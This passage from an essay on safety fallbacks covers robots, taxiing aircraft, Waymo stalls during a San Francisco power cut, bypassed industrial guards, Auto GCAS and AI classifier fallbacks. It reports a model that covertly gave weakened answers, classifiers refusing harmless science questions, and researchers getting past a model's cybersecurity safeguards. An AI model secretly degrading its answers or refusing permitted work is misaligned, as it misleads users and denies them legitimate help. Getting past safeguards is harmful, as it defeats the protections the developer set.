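On the curved track, the guarded robot was almost exactly as fast as the unguarded one, and Jäger and colleagues infer that the decision module never had to switch to the fallback. On the square track, the unguarded robot strayed up to 1.375 metres from the path, so it needed a safeguard. But the guarded robot was barely faster than the fallback alone, so the owner could have removed the neural network with almost no loss of speed. The drone has a similar competitiveness ratio, but its guarded system is much faster than its fallback. An owner therefore needs to compare the guarded system with both the fallback and the unguarded system.

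The dwell time explains much of the result on the square track. In the 12.45-second dwell time, the robot travels about 6 metres at 0.5 m/s, and the straight sections are only 7.5 and 10 metres long. So if a corner triggers a takeover, the fallback drives most of the next straight, where the neural network could have driven safely and faster. The network regains control shortly before the next corner, which may trigger another takeover.

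Jäger and colleagues suggest using an average dwell time instead, which allows some quick returns as long as the switches are far enough apart on average. They note that this would need stricter monitoring. They also blame the fallback's simplicity, which made the analysis possible but kept the recoverable set small and recovery slow.

The fallback's speed limit matters too. For comparison, Jäger and colleagues tested a standard controller called regulated pure pursuit. It averaged 0.949 m/s on the square track, nearly twice as fast as the guarded neural network, and never strayed more than 0.734 metres from the path, within the 1-metre limit. Thirty runs don't prove that the controller is safe, but the researchers accept that its results point to room for improvement in their fallback.

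Some of the caution turned out to be useful. The simulations predicted that the robot would stay within 0.681 metres of the path once the fallback took over. On the square track, the guarded robot reached 0.708 metres with the fully trained network and 0.936 metres with a second network whose training Jäger and colleagues had deliberately stopped early. The random paths in their analysis had not included such sharp corners. The robot stayed within the real limit of 1 metre only because that limit was looser than the predicted one.

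### Taxiing aircraft

In the drone and robot tests, the decision module had the machine's position. This is harder to arrange for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along a taxiway, because the unverified component is the one that estimates the aircraft's position. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes this component, a neural network called TaxiNet, which uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is heading. A simple controller then steers according to that estimate.

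*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), a study of autonomous taxiing, sets a limit of 2 metres on the aircraft's true distance from the centre line. If TaxiNet, the network that estimates this distance from images, gives half a metre when the true distance is 3 metres, a decision module that relies on TaxiNet will not intervene. The module needs an independent measurement, or some way to recognise images that the network is likely to misread. Either can add false rejections. For example, if the independent sensor may be wrong by 1 metre, the module has to intervene whenever the sensor shows more than 1 metre, even though the aircraft may be well within the limit.

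In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for conditions in which the Boeing system fails. They found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centre line or left the runway. They used these failures to retrain the network, which eliminated several of them and improved the system's overall performance.

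A search of this kind can show that a fallback is needed, but not how often it would take over in normal service, because the search deliberately concentrates on bad conditions. The retrained network should trigger fewer interventions under the same rule, because it strays less often. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

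Cofer and colleagues presented a runtime assurance system for learning-based taxiing at an avionics conference in 2020. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites it alongside a flight test of a guarded collision-avoidance network. The obvious fallback for a taxiing aircraft is to stop. This protects the aircraft, but at a busy airport it would delay every aircraft behind it. The formula accounts for these delays only if *V*<sub>B</sub> includes losses to other people, in which case *V*<sub>B</sub> can be negative.

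### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government reported in *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) that at one point 130,000 customers had no electricity and Waymo's driverless taxis were stopping in the street mid-ride. The cars stopped and waited when their software was not confident enough to proceed. This rule is similar to a Simplex fallback, although Waymo's fallback was not a verified controller in that sense.

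Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. On one Saturday, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a sharp rise in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo says the total also includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic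 and erratic drivers.

Even if all these stops had happened at dark signals, the cars would have crossed more than three-quarters of the 7,000 signals without such a long wait. The stops add up to at least 53 hours. If all 829 cars had been in the area for the full 11 hours, this would be about 0.6% of their time. The true share must be higher, since many stops lasted longer than two minutes and many cars spent less time there. Only Waymo and the regulator can calculate it, because Waymo treats the detailed records as confidential.

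Even a share of a few per cent would not look alarming in the drone simulation. The stops in San Francisco did so much damage because they happened together. Waymo reports that its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours of the power cut. At about 5 p.m., the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended service.

Such a system can deteriorate quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each need a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer ten a minute. If eight requests arrive each minute, a typical car waits a few seconds. If 15 arrive, the backlog grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes, even though the request rate has not doubled. The formula treats the cost of a takeover as constant, which is reasonable for one drone but not for a large fleet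 that depends on the same few people, because that cost rises with the wait.

Blocked roads made the delays worse. Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. To clear a jam like this, someone may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car as independent. Waymo said at a later city hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers to police, fire and ambulance crews calling its emergency hotline, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority.

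*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the disruption to other people. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, so ending new rides did not clear the streets quickly.

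The city acknowledges that it can't easily separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut, and that its records are incomplete because its staff were busy. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had to move a car themselves, while the city's records show at least four. Either way, hardly any of the harm fell on Waymo, so a company that counted only its own lost fares would greatly underestimate the harm its fallback causes.

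In the first example, a fallback share of 5% left the robot worth 92 an hour because the fallback was still worth 40. If the fallback produces nothing, the total falls to 90, the same as the unguarded robot. If it blocks a road and costs other people 100 for each hour it runs, the total is 85. The robot would then be worth more without the gatekeeper, even though its accidents would cost 10 an hour.

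Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who had criticised the RSS distance formula, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. By this account, stopping when unsure was reasonable for each car, and the mistake was running so many without a plan for all of them stopping at once. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo employed 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That may be plenty when requests arrive independently, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars send them at once.

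Waymo responded by adding an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, revising its response to power cuts, and improving its staffing for major incidents. It also reduced the number of requests by letting operators mark a region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, as saying that cars there now "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of an "abundance of caution" when its service was new and was now adapting them to the service's current size.

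This second change is a form of loosening, because the cars now cross some junctions where they would previously have waited for a check. It may have reduced safety only slightly or not at all. Most of the stopped cars eventually drove on, which suggests that many of the requests were unnecessary, but a junction that is clear after ten minutes may not have been clear when the car first stopped. The best evidence would be how often a remote worker told a car not to proceed, but neither Waymo's post nor its filing includes that figure. If this almost never happened, the check was mostly producing false rejections, but if it happened one time in 50, the check may have prevented some collisions.

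Waymo's changes dealt mainly with dark traffic lights, but other events can also stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, KQED reported. Marking a region as blacked out would probably not have helped.

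## What do people do when a safety system intervenes too often?

Waymo publicly reduced its cars' requests for help after a whole city saw, during a power cut, how disruptive they could be. Other organisations have weakened safety systems more quietly, and outsiders found out only when a fatal accident was investigated. The US aviation regulator weakened an altitude warning system in Guam in the 1990s, and Uber did the same to the automatic braking on a test car in Arizona. Weakening safety systems is so common in German factories that accident insurers run surveys on it.

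These systems all interrupted people's work to prevent a rare accident, as a gatekeeper would, although none was a verified fallback and the one in Guam could only give a warning.

### The altitude warning at Guam

The Minimum Safe Altitude Warning system is radar software that alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for it on Guam, a US island in the western Pacific. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, people complained about the high rate of false alarms there, and the software patch that followed "rendered the program useless".

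In August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, descended below its minimum altitude while approaching Guam at night. No one at the approach control centre noticed, and the plane hit a hill about 3.3 nautical miles from the runway. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its *Aviation Accident Report* gives the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly, and the other two crew members' failure to check what he was doing. It lists the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning system as a contributing factor, even though the tower controller would have had to pass the warning on and the crew would then have had to act on it. The Board also found the FAA's quality assurance for the system inadequate,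 according to the findings reproduced in FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022).

Accounts of who silenced the system differ. FlightGlobal reports that controllers had turned off the audible alarm because of nuisance alerts, whereas the NTSB holds the FAA responsible. The difference matters because a controller who mutes an alarm affects one workstation, while a software patch affects every flight the system monitors. The patch may have been meant only to loosen the system, but if it left the program useless, it was a bypass in practice. From their desks, controllers can't easily tell a warning system that is quiet because it has become accurate from one that can no longer raise an alarm, unless somebody tests it with an aircraft that is too low.

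The controllers' irritation is easy to understand, because when danger is very rare, nearly all the alarms from even a fairly accurate system are false. Suppose one approach in 100,000 is dangerously low, and the system catches every one but also raises an alarm on one safe approach in 100. Controllers would then hear about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. If the system raised false alarms a tenth as often, they would still hear about 100 for every real one.

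### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers the crash. KQED reported from the preliminary findings that the system detected her about six seconds before impact but did not determine that it needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before.

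IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg. Each time, it treated her as a new object and lost the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that the car would hit her. When it finally registered the danger, a feature called "action suppression" delayed the braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this feature to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres.

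In the preliminary report's simpler account, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018), Uber did not enable emergency braking while the car was under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", and relied on a human driver to intervene instead. According to the preliminary report, the system was not designed to alert the driver, but IEEE Spectrum says it did so as it suppressed the braking. Either way, the driver had about a second to react. A video shows the driver looking down just before the crash. The driver began to steer less than a second before the impact and braked only after it.

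A one-second delay before braking can make sense, because braking hard for a shadow can cause a rear-end collision and a second look at the sensor data will often show that nothing is there. If the software usually detects a real obstacle five seconds before impact, the delay still leaves four seconds, but if it detects the obstacle only 1.3 seconds before impact, the delay leaves 0.3 seconds. Braking at 8 m/s² slows a car by about 29 km/h every second, so braking too late to prevent a collision can still make it much less violent. The delay was therefore most harmful in emergencies that the software recognised late.

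The unstable classification that delayed the response may also have caused some of the false alarms. If so, better perception would have led to fewer false alarms and a faster response, whereas the delay reduced false alarms by making the response slower.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking system. IEEE Spectrum attributes this to possible interference between Volvo's radar and Uber's sensors, so false alarms do not explain the whole decision. Disabling two automatic safeguards might have been tolerable with a reliable substitute, but Uber relied on a person to watch a car that mostly drove itself.

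### Defeated guards on German machines

We know about the Guam and Tempe cases because people died. To find out how often people bypass a safety system without an accident, we need a sample that wasn't selected for accidents. German accident insurers have collected something close to that.

Guards keep workers away from moving machinery. Many are doors with a switch that stops the machine when somebody opens the door. Workers bypass the switch by plugging a spare copy of the door's half into the other half, wiring around the switch, or removing it, so the machine runs with the door open.

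Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, used one questionnaire to ask safety experts and others how common bypassing was, and another to examine particular machines. The 940 people who answered the first questionnaire estimated that just under 37% of the guards on metalworking machines were bypassed, permanently or some of the time. Safety specialists employed by the firms put the share lower, at almost a third. These figures come from the full German text, published by the insurers' umbrella association DGUV.

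DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey of 839 people across all industries. Respondents estimated that workers defeat guards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. These figures don't show an improvement on the earlier survey, because they are shares of machines in all industries and the earlier figure was a share of guards in metalworking. In wood and metal processing, the closest match, the later estimate was 39.6% of machines. Most respondents (57%) thought that the practice had declined over the previous ten years. All of these figures are impressions, and the respondents chose to take part, so the true share could be well above or below them.

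Time was the most common explanation. In the 2006 study, 43% of the reasons respondents gave concerned faster work, pressure to perform or higher output. Among the machine operators who answered the second questionnaire, about a quarter said that defeating the guard made the work faster and more productive, and some wanted a better view of what the machine was doing. In about 9% of cases, the job could not be done with the guard in place.

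When respondents rated how much the guards interfered with work, blocking the view scored highest, at 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 4. Slowing the work and interrupting it both scored about 2. The guard blocked the view all the time, even when it never stopped the machine, so a log of interventions would not record the worst complaint.

In the later survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting as a task for which workers most often defeat guards, 52% named setup, and 51% named repairs. In these tasks, people need to see the machine move while they work on it. In the 2006 study, about 30 to 40% of the machines on which workers had defeated a guard for setup or automatic running could not be used safely for that task with the guard working. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), from a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting, concludes that manufacturers should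 reduce the incentive to defeat guards by paying more attention to users' needs. Of the machines in the sample, 58% dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main problem.

Defeating a guard took about 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of cases needed no special tool or other material effort. If an operator opens the door 20 times a shift and loses one minute each time the guard stops the machine, defeating the guard saves more time than it takes within a single shift. In more than 90% of cases, the operator could also restore the guard quickly, for instance before an inspection. But when workers defeated a guard for one special task, in 69% of cases they did not restore it when the machine went back to automatic operation.

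Allowing exceptions to a safety rule is risky because an exception can outlast the reason for it. An operator may have a good reason to disable a guard for ten minutes of setup, but if it stays disabled, the next shift works at an unguarded machine. In about 5% of cases, the operators did not know that somebody had disabled the guard.

Inspectors and safety specialists also rated the danger from the defeated guards higher than operators did, at an average of 4.23 compared with 2.53 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). DGUV's explanation is that people who have done something a thousand times without an accident come to believe that none will happen. Suppose one unguarded opening in 100,000 leads to an injury. An operator who opens the guard 20 times a day, 220 days a year, can then expect about 23 years between injuries. Most operators will have years of evidence that the guard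 is unnecessary, but in a factory with 100 such operators, somebody will be hurt about every three months.

Inspectors filled in the second questionnaire when they found a defeated guard on a routine visit or when staff pointed one out. Of the 202 cases, 27 involved an accident on the machine and 13 a near-accident. About 80% had neither on record, and the defeated guard did not cause all of the accidents and near-accidents in the rest. Someone who knew only about Guam and Tempe would expect a much worse record. The sample is also biased, because obvious tampering is easier to find than a change in software. It also omits any accident that happened after the questionnaire was filled in.

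A low rate per machine can still add up to many injuries. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) cites experts who attribute about a quarter of all work accidents on machines to defeated guards. This figure is also an estimate, because the official accident statistics did not record tampering as a cause when the insurers began their research.

Managers often know that guards have been defeated. In the later survey, half of the respondents reported a case in which a superior knew, and only 17% could rule it out. Where superiors tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated guards, compared with 23% elsewhere. In those workplaces, 37% of respondents reported an accident, compared with 18% elsewhere. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, calls superiors the best protection until every workplace has guards that are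 easy to use and hard to defeat. The figures fit that view but do not prove it, because managers may also tolerate tampering when the guards in their factory are unusually bad.

In 19 of the 202 cases, the manufacturer's installation or maintenance staff had shown the customer how to defeat the guard, and in ten the machine came with a way to do so, such as a code or a key.

### Auto GCAS and the ordering of requirements

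The designers of the F-16's Auto GCAS treated pilots' patience as limited. They ranked the system's requirements in this order: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last because a system that could fly a healthy aircraft into danger would be worse than none. Pilots would also probably switch off a system that kept interrupting low flying, and it would then prevent no collisions. The ranking also settles arguments about margins. If starting the recovery a second earlier would save a few more aircraft but interrupt ordinary low-level flights, the second requirement takes priority and the system waits. The 1.5-second limit from the 1995 pilot study quantified this requirement.

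The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, says the recovery starts "at the last instant". An alert pilot will normally have pulled up by then. If the system does act, the pilot has probably lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixated on a target, so an intervention is much more likely to be a real rescue than a false alarm. Starting so late leaves little room for error. The system relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain map, and a mistake in either could use up the remaining margin, while a more cautious system would still have some left.

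Testing such a system takes two kinds of flight. In one, the pilot flies at the ground to check that the system recovers the aircraft. In the other, the pilot flies as low and as hard as a real mission requires to check that the system does nothing. Only the second kind can reveal nuisance activations. Air Combat Command reports that the tests, which finished in autumn 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries with no failures. If those recoveries were independent trials and resembled real service, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 560. This bound doesn't measure the nuisance rate, because a recovery can work perfectly when nobody needed it.

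The number of saves has grown slowly. Air Combat Command had counted four by May 2016, when more than 600 F-16s had the software. AFRL later counted ten aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest save in July 2020. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) quoted Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, as saying that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. This figure comes from the manufacturer and was announced along with a sale to the Israeli air force.

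The system saved twelve aircraft in about 12 years, or about one a year. If each of 600 F-16s had one nuisance activation a year, there would be 600 nuisance activations for every aircraft saved. Most pilots would then know the system only as a nuisance, even though one such activation a year sounds like an excellent rate for a single aircraft.

Pilots also had an unusually strong reason to want the system. According to Air Force data cited by AFRL, collisions with the ground accounted for about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths. The pilots who had to put up with false pull-ups were also the ones whose lives a real one would save. The Air Force had a financial reason too, because the research that led to the system's approval estimated that each dollar spent on it would preserve $65 worth of aircraft.

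The number of saves does not measure how often pilots turn the system off or use the override that Defence Blog mentions. It also leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent, and it comes from organisations with an interest in the system's success. The institutions that pay for the system do seem satisfied. The F-35 has had a version since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will put it on two more types of jet. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes the F-16 version as being expanded and upgraded.

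AFRL's later system for preventing collisions between aircraft, Auto ICAS, also waits until the last possible instant to intervene, so that pilots can still deliberately fly near each other when practising close combat. AFRL demonstrated it in flight tests in 2017. The obstacle to using it then was the service's lack of a suitable data link between aircraft, not pilots' impatience with the system.

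### Collision warnings in airliners

On airliners, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and the pilots usually carry out the manoeuvre themselves. Pilots who distrust the system can therefore respond late, weakly or not at all without switching it off.

TCAS estimates how soon two aircraft will be closest to each other and issues an instruction when that time and the expected separation fall below fixed limits. This can produce alerts even when both crews are following safe, planned routes, for example on approaches to parallel runways.

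The designers of its successor, ACAS X, took unnecessary alerts into account. They model how aircraft are likely to move, and they assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to alerts and changes of instruction. A computer works out in advance which instruction, if any, has the lowest expected penalty in each situation. If the designers count a collision as 10,000 times as bad as an alert, the system should issue an alert only when it lowers the chance of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000.

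How sensitive an alert system should be depends on how often pilots follow its alerts. Suppose a cautious system gives alerts in 100 encounters, including all ten that would otherwise end in a collision, and pilots follow 60% of the alerts. It prevents six collisions. If a second system gives only 40 alerts and misses one of the ten collisions, but pilots follow 80% of its alerts, it prevents about seven. The second system is safer as long as pilots follow more than two-thirds of its alerts. At 60%, it would prevent fewer than six collisions. Fewer alerts therefore improve safety only if people respond better to the ones that remain, and designers have to measure whether they do.

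### Do more false alarms lead to more bypass?

Guam and Tempe both support the claim that people bypass safety systems that intervene too often, since false alarms led to the decision in each case. But two cases can't show how bypassing varies with the false-alarm rate. That would require comparing similar systems with different false-alarm rates, used by similar people for similar work.

A simple model helps to separate the possible causes. Suppose a safety system intervenes *r* times an hour, and each intervention costs the person in charge of it *c*. That person believes that the system prevents an accident with probability *p* in any hour, and an accident would cost them *L*. Bypassing the system costs them *e* an hour, in effort and in the risk of punishment. They gain by bypassing it if

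*r*·*c* > *p*·*L* + *e*.

Suppose a guard stops a machine three times an hour, and each stop costs the operator $1. The guard prevents one accident in 100,000 hours, and the accident would cost the operator the equivalent of $500,000. The guard therefore costs $3 an hour and saves an average of $5, so the operator should keep it even if bypassing it is free. If the operator believes the danger is only a quarter as great, the guard seems to save only $1.25 an hour, and bypassing it looks sensible. Halving the number of stops would not change that, because the guard would still cost $1.50 an hour. Cutting the cost of each stop to 40 cents would, because three stops an hour would then cost $1.20.

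The table compares the four systems for which we know something about these quantities.

| System | What an intervention costs | Who bears that cost | Whom the system protects | How people can disable it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude warning, Guam | Attention | Controllers | Crew and passengers | Change to the software |
| Emergency braking, Tempe | Sudden braking | Uber, its test driver and traffic behind | People in and around the car | Change to the software |
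| Guard door on a machine | Time, and often a clear view | Operator and employer | Mainly the operator | Spare part or wire, about 12 minutes |
| Auto GCAS | A 5g pull and an interrupted manoeuvre | Pilot | Pilot | Control in the cockpit |

The German surveys are the best evidence that how much an intervention hinders work matters separately from the rate of false alarms. In the later survey, 45% of respondents said that workers often or permanently defeat movable guards such as doors, while 15% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when something breaks a beam. Both kinds interrupt the work when a person gets too close. DGUV says the difference is because people generally find the second kind less of a hindrance, and an operator can see through a light beam. Light barriers may also be harder to defeat, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

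In Guam and Tempe, the people who put up with the false alarms were mostly not in danger themselves. In the model, this makes *L* small for whoever decides, so even a modest nuisance can be enough to make them bypass the system. But people also bypass systems that protect their own bodies. The machine operators get most of the benefit of the guard and still defeat it, apparently because they think the danger is slight. Nearly a third of them regarded the guard as harassment and said that the machine didn't need one. F-16 pilots face a danger that has killed many of their colleagues, so they are less likely to underestimate it.

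People don't always disable a safety system just because it is easy to disable. Guards are easy to defeat and workers often defeat them, but Auto GCAS has an override within the pilot's reach and has still built up a record of saves. Ease probably matters mainly because it lets people act on a dislike they already have. This may be why respondents in the later German survey favored other measures over making safeguards harder to defeat. When asked what helps most, 72% chose more intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine, and 67% chose a clear commitment from management, while 54% chose safeguards that are harder to defeat.

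The damage also depends on whether people weaken a safety system one machine at a time or for many people at once. A German operator who defeats a guard endangers the people at one machine, and a colleague or an inspector may notice. The FAA's software change removed a layer of protection from every approach to Guam, and Uber's design affected all the cars that ran the same software. An AI developer would be in the FAA's position, because it could loosen its product's gatekeeper for every user at once.

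## What happened when AI companies put fallbacks on general models?

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote, and may have loosened, a safety filter for every user of Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. The filter checks each request and sends the ones it flags to a less capable model, much as a decision module switches to a fallback.

This filter is a classifier, an AI system trained on examples to sort requests into allowed and blocked. Nobody has proved anything about its behavior, and it can miss dangerous requests as well as reject harmless ones. The less capable model used as the fallback is also unverified. Filters like this therefore provide evidence about how rejections hurt users of a general AI and how developers respond, but little evidence about how much a verified gatekeeper would reject.

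### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies got Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Claude Opus 4.8 answered any request a classifier flagged, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal.

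Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In biology and chemistry, it chose to send most requests to Opus because it no longer trusted its older, narrower filter to stop well-resourced attackers. It later said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Many false rejections were therefore deliberate, because the classifier was enforcing a specification stricter than safety required.

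The 5% figure covers correct rejections as well as false ones, and it counts sessions rather than requests. The difference between sessions and requests matters because one flagged request can affect many later ones. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on Opus after a switch unless the user changes it back. If the user does, the classifier may flag it again because the original request is still in the conversation.

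This resembles the dwell time that slowed the path-following robot. Suppose 100 sessions contain 20 requests each, and the classifier flags the second request in five of them. The classifier has flagged 0.25% of the requests, but Opus answers 4.75% of them if nobody switches back.

Developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got a refusal by default when a request was blocked. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, told them to request a fallback on every call, including calls by secondary agents. If one of several agents hit a block, only that agent switched to Opus. If a developer forgot the setting in one part of a program, the gatekeeper there could only refuse blocked requests, not send them to Opus.

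### Biologists and benchmark testers

An average of 5% can hide users for whom the model hardly works. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 fell back to Opus at the start of essentially every session on his account. *It blocked us at 'hello'* recounts that one of those sessions contained only a greeting. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology set off the safeguards, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the same question got a normal answer a day or so later.

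An anonymous test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, tried to measure the pattern with 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight academic subjects. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of them (36%), including one about natural selection in giraffes, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifiers blocked no questions in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security, but they blocked 8 of 15 in college medicine, 9 in college chemistry, 11 in virology and all 15 in high-school biology.

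With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance. But if the classifiers blocked less than 80% of high-school biology questions like these, they would probably not have blocked all 15. The overall 36% depends on which subjects were chosen, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users were blocked. The computer security result covers only exam questions about concepts, which are very different from practical security work.

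*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis also saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the figure was about 35%. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

Vals AI scored the model twice, once with Opus answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure, so the results allow a direct comparison between switching to Opus and refusing.

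| Test | Blocked questions go to Opus 4.8 | Blocked questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Whether the gatekeeper switched models or refused made almost no difference to the overall index. On the science questions, refusing would have lowered the score by about 40%. A capable fallback can therefore prevent most of the performance loss from false rejections on questions that both models can answer.

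A fallback helps less where the advanced model is much better than it. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the combined system passed 17.6% of the tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus. The reported pass rate over all tasks was 22.0%. If the diverted tasks were no harder than the others, the competitiveness ratio was about 0.96. Weighting the two pass rates by a 35% fallback rate instead gives about 0.92. Neither estimate is reliable, since science tasks may be harder or easier than the rest.

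### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard against helping other companies develop frontier models, the most advanced general AI systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, explains that the company feared speeding up developers whose systems pose similar risks without similar safeguards. At first, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to such requests without telling the user.

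Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original text that thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The 5% figure is a share of sessions and concerns a different safeguard, so neither figure can be used to check the other.

Researchers still objected strongly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the limits "secret sabotage", and Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, who called them "appalling". The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they do in biology and cybersecurity.

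In this case, the rate of interventions was a poor measure of their harm. A user who gets a weakened answer without a notice can't tell it from the model's best attempt. Users then have reason to suspect every disappointing answer, including those in organisations the safeguard never affects. They also can't report false rejections they can't see, so Anthropic would have lost one way of finding mistakes.

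Anthropic said it hid the safeguard to limit false positives. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. After the reversal, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. If so, some harmless requests now go to Opus because Anthropic is open about what it blocks. Most of the critics would probably accept that, since they can see when it happens and use another model.

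### Suspension and a stricter classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method gave access only to routine defensive work, which several less capable models could also do.

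Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, "at the cost of flagging benign requests more often" in routine coding and debugging. The company gave no rate for these extra flags. The 99% figure covers only that method, and a classifier trained against one method may do worse against others.

According to the same post, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and Fable 5's margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin makes it less likely that a harmful request gets through. It also limits the harm from minor failures, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier still reaches only material that is very unlikely to be dangerous. Much of the margin therefore protects against real uncertainty.

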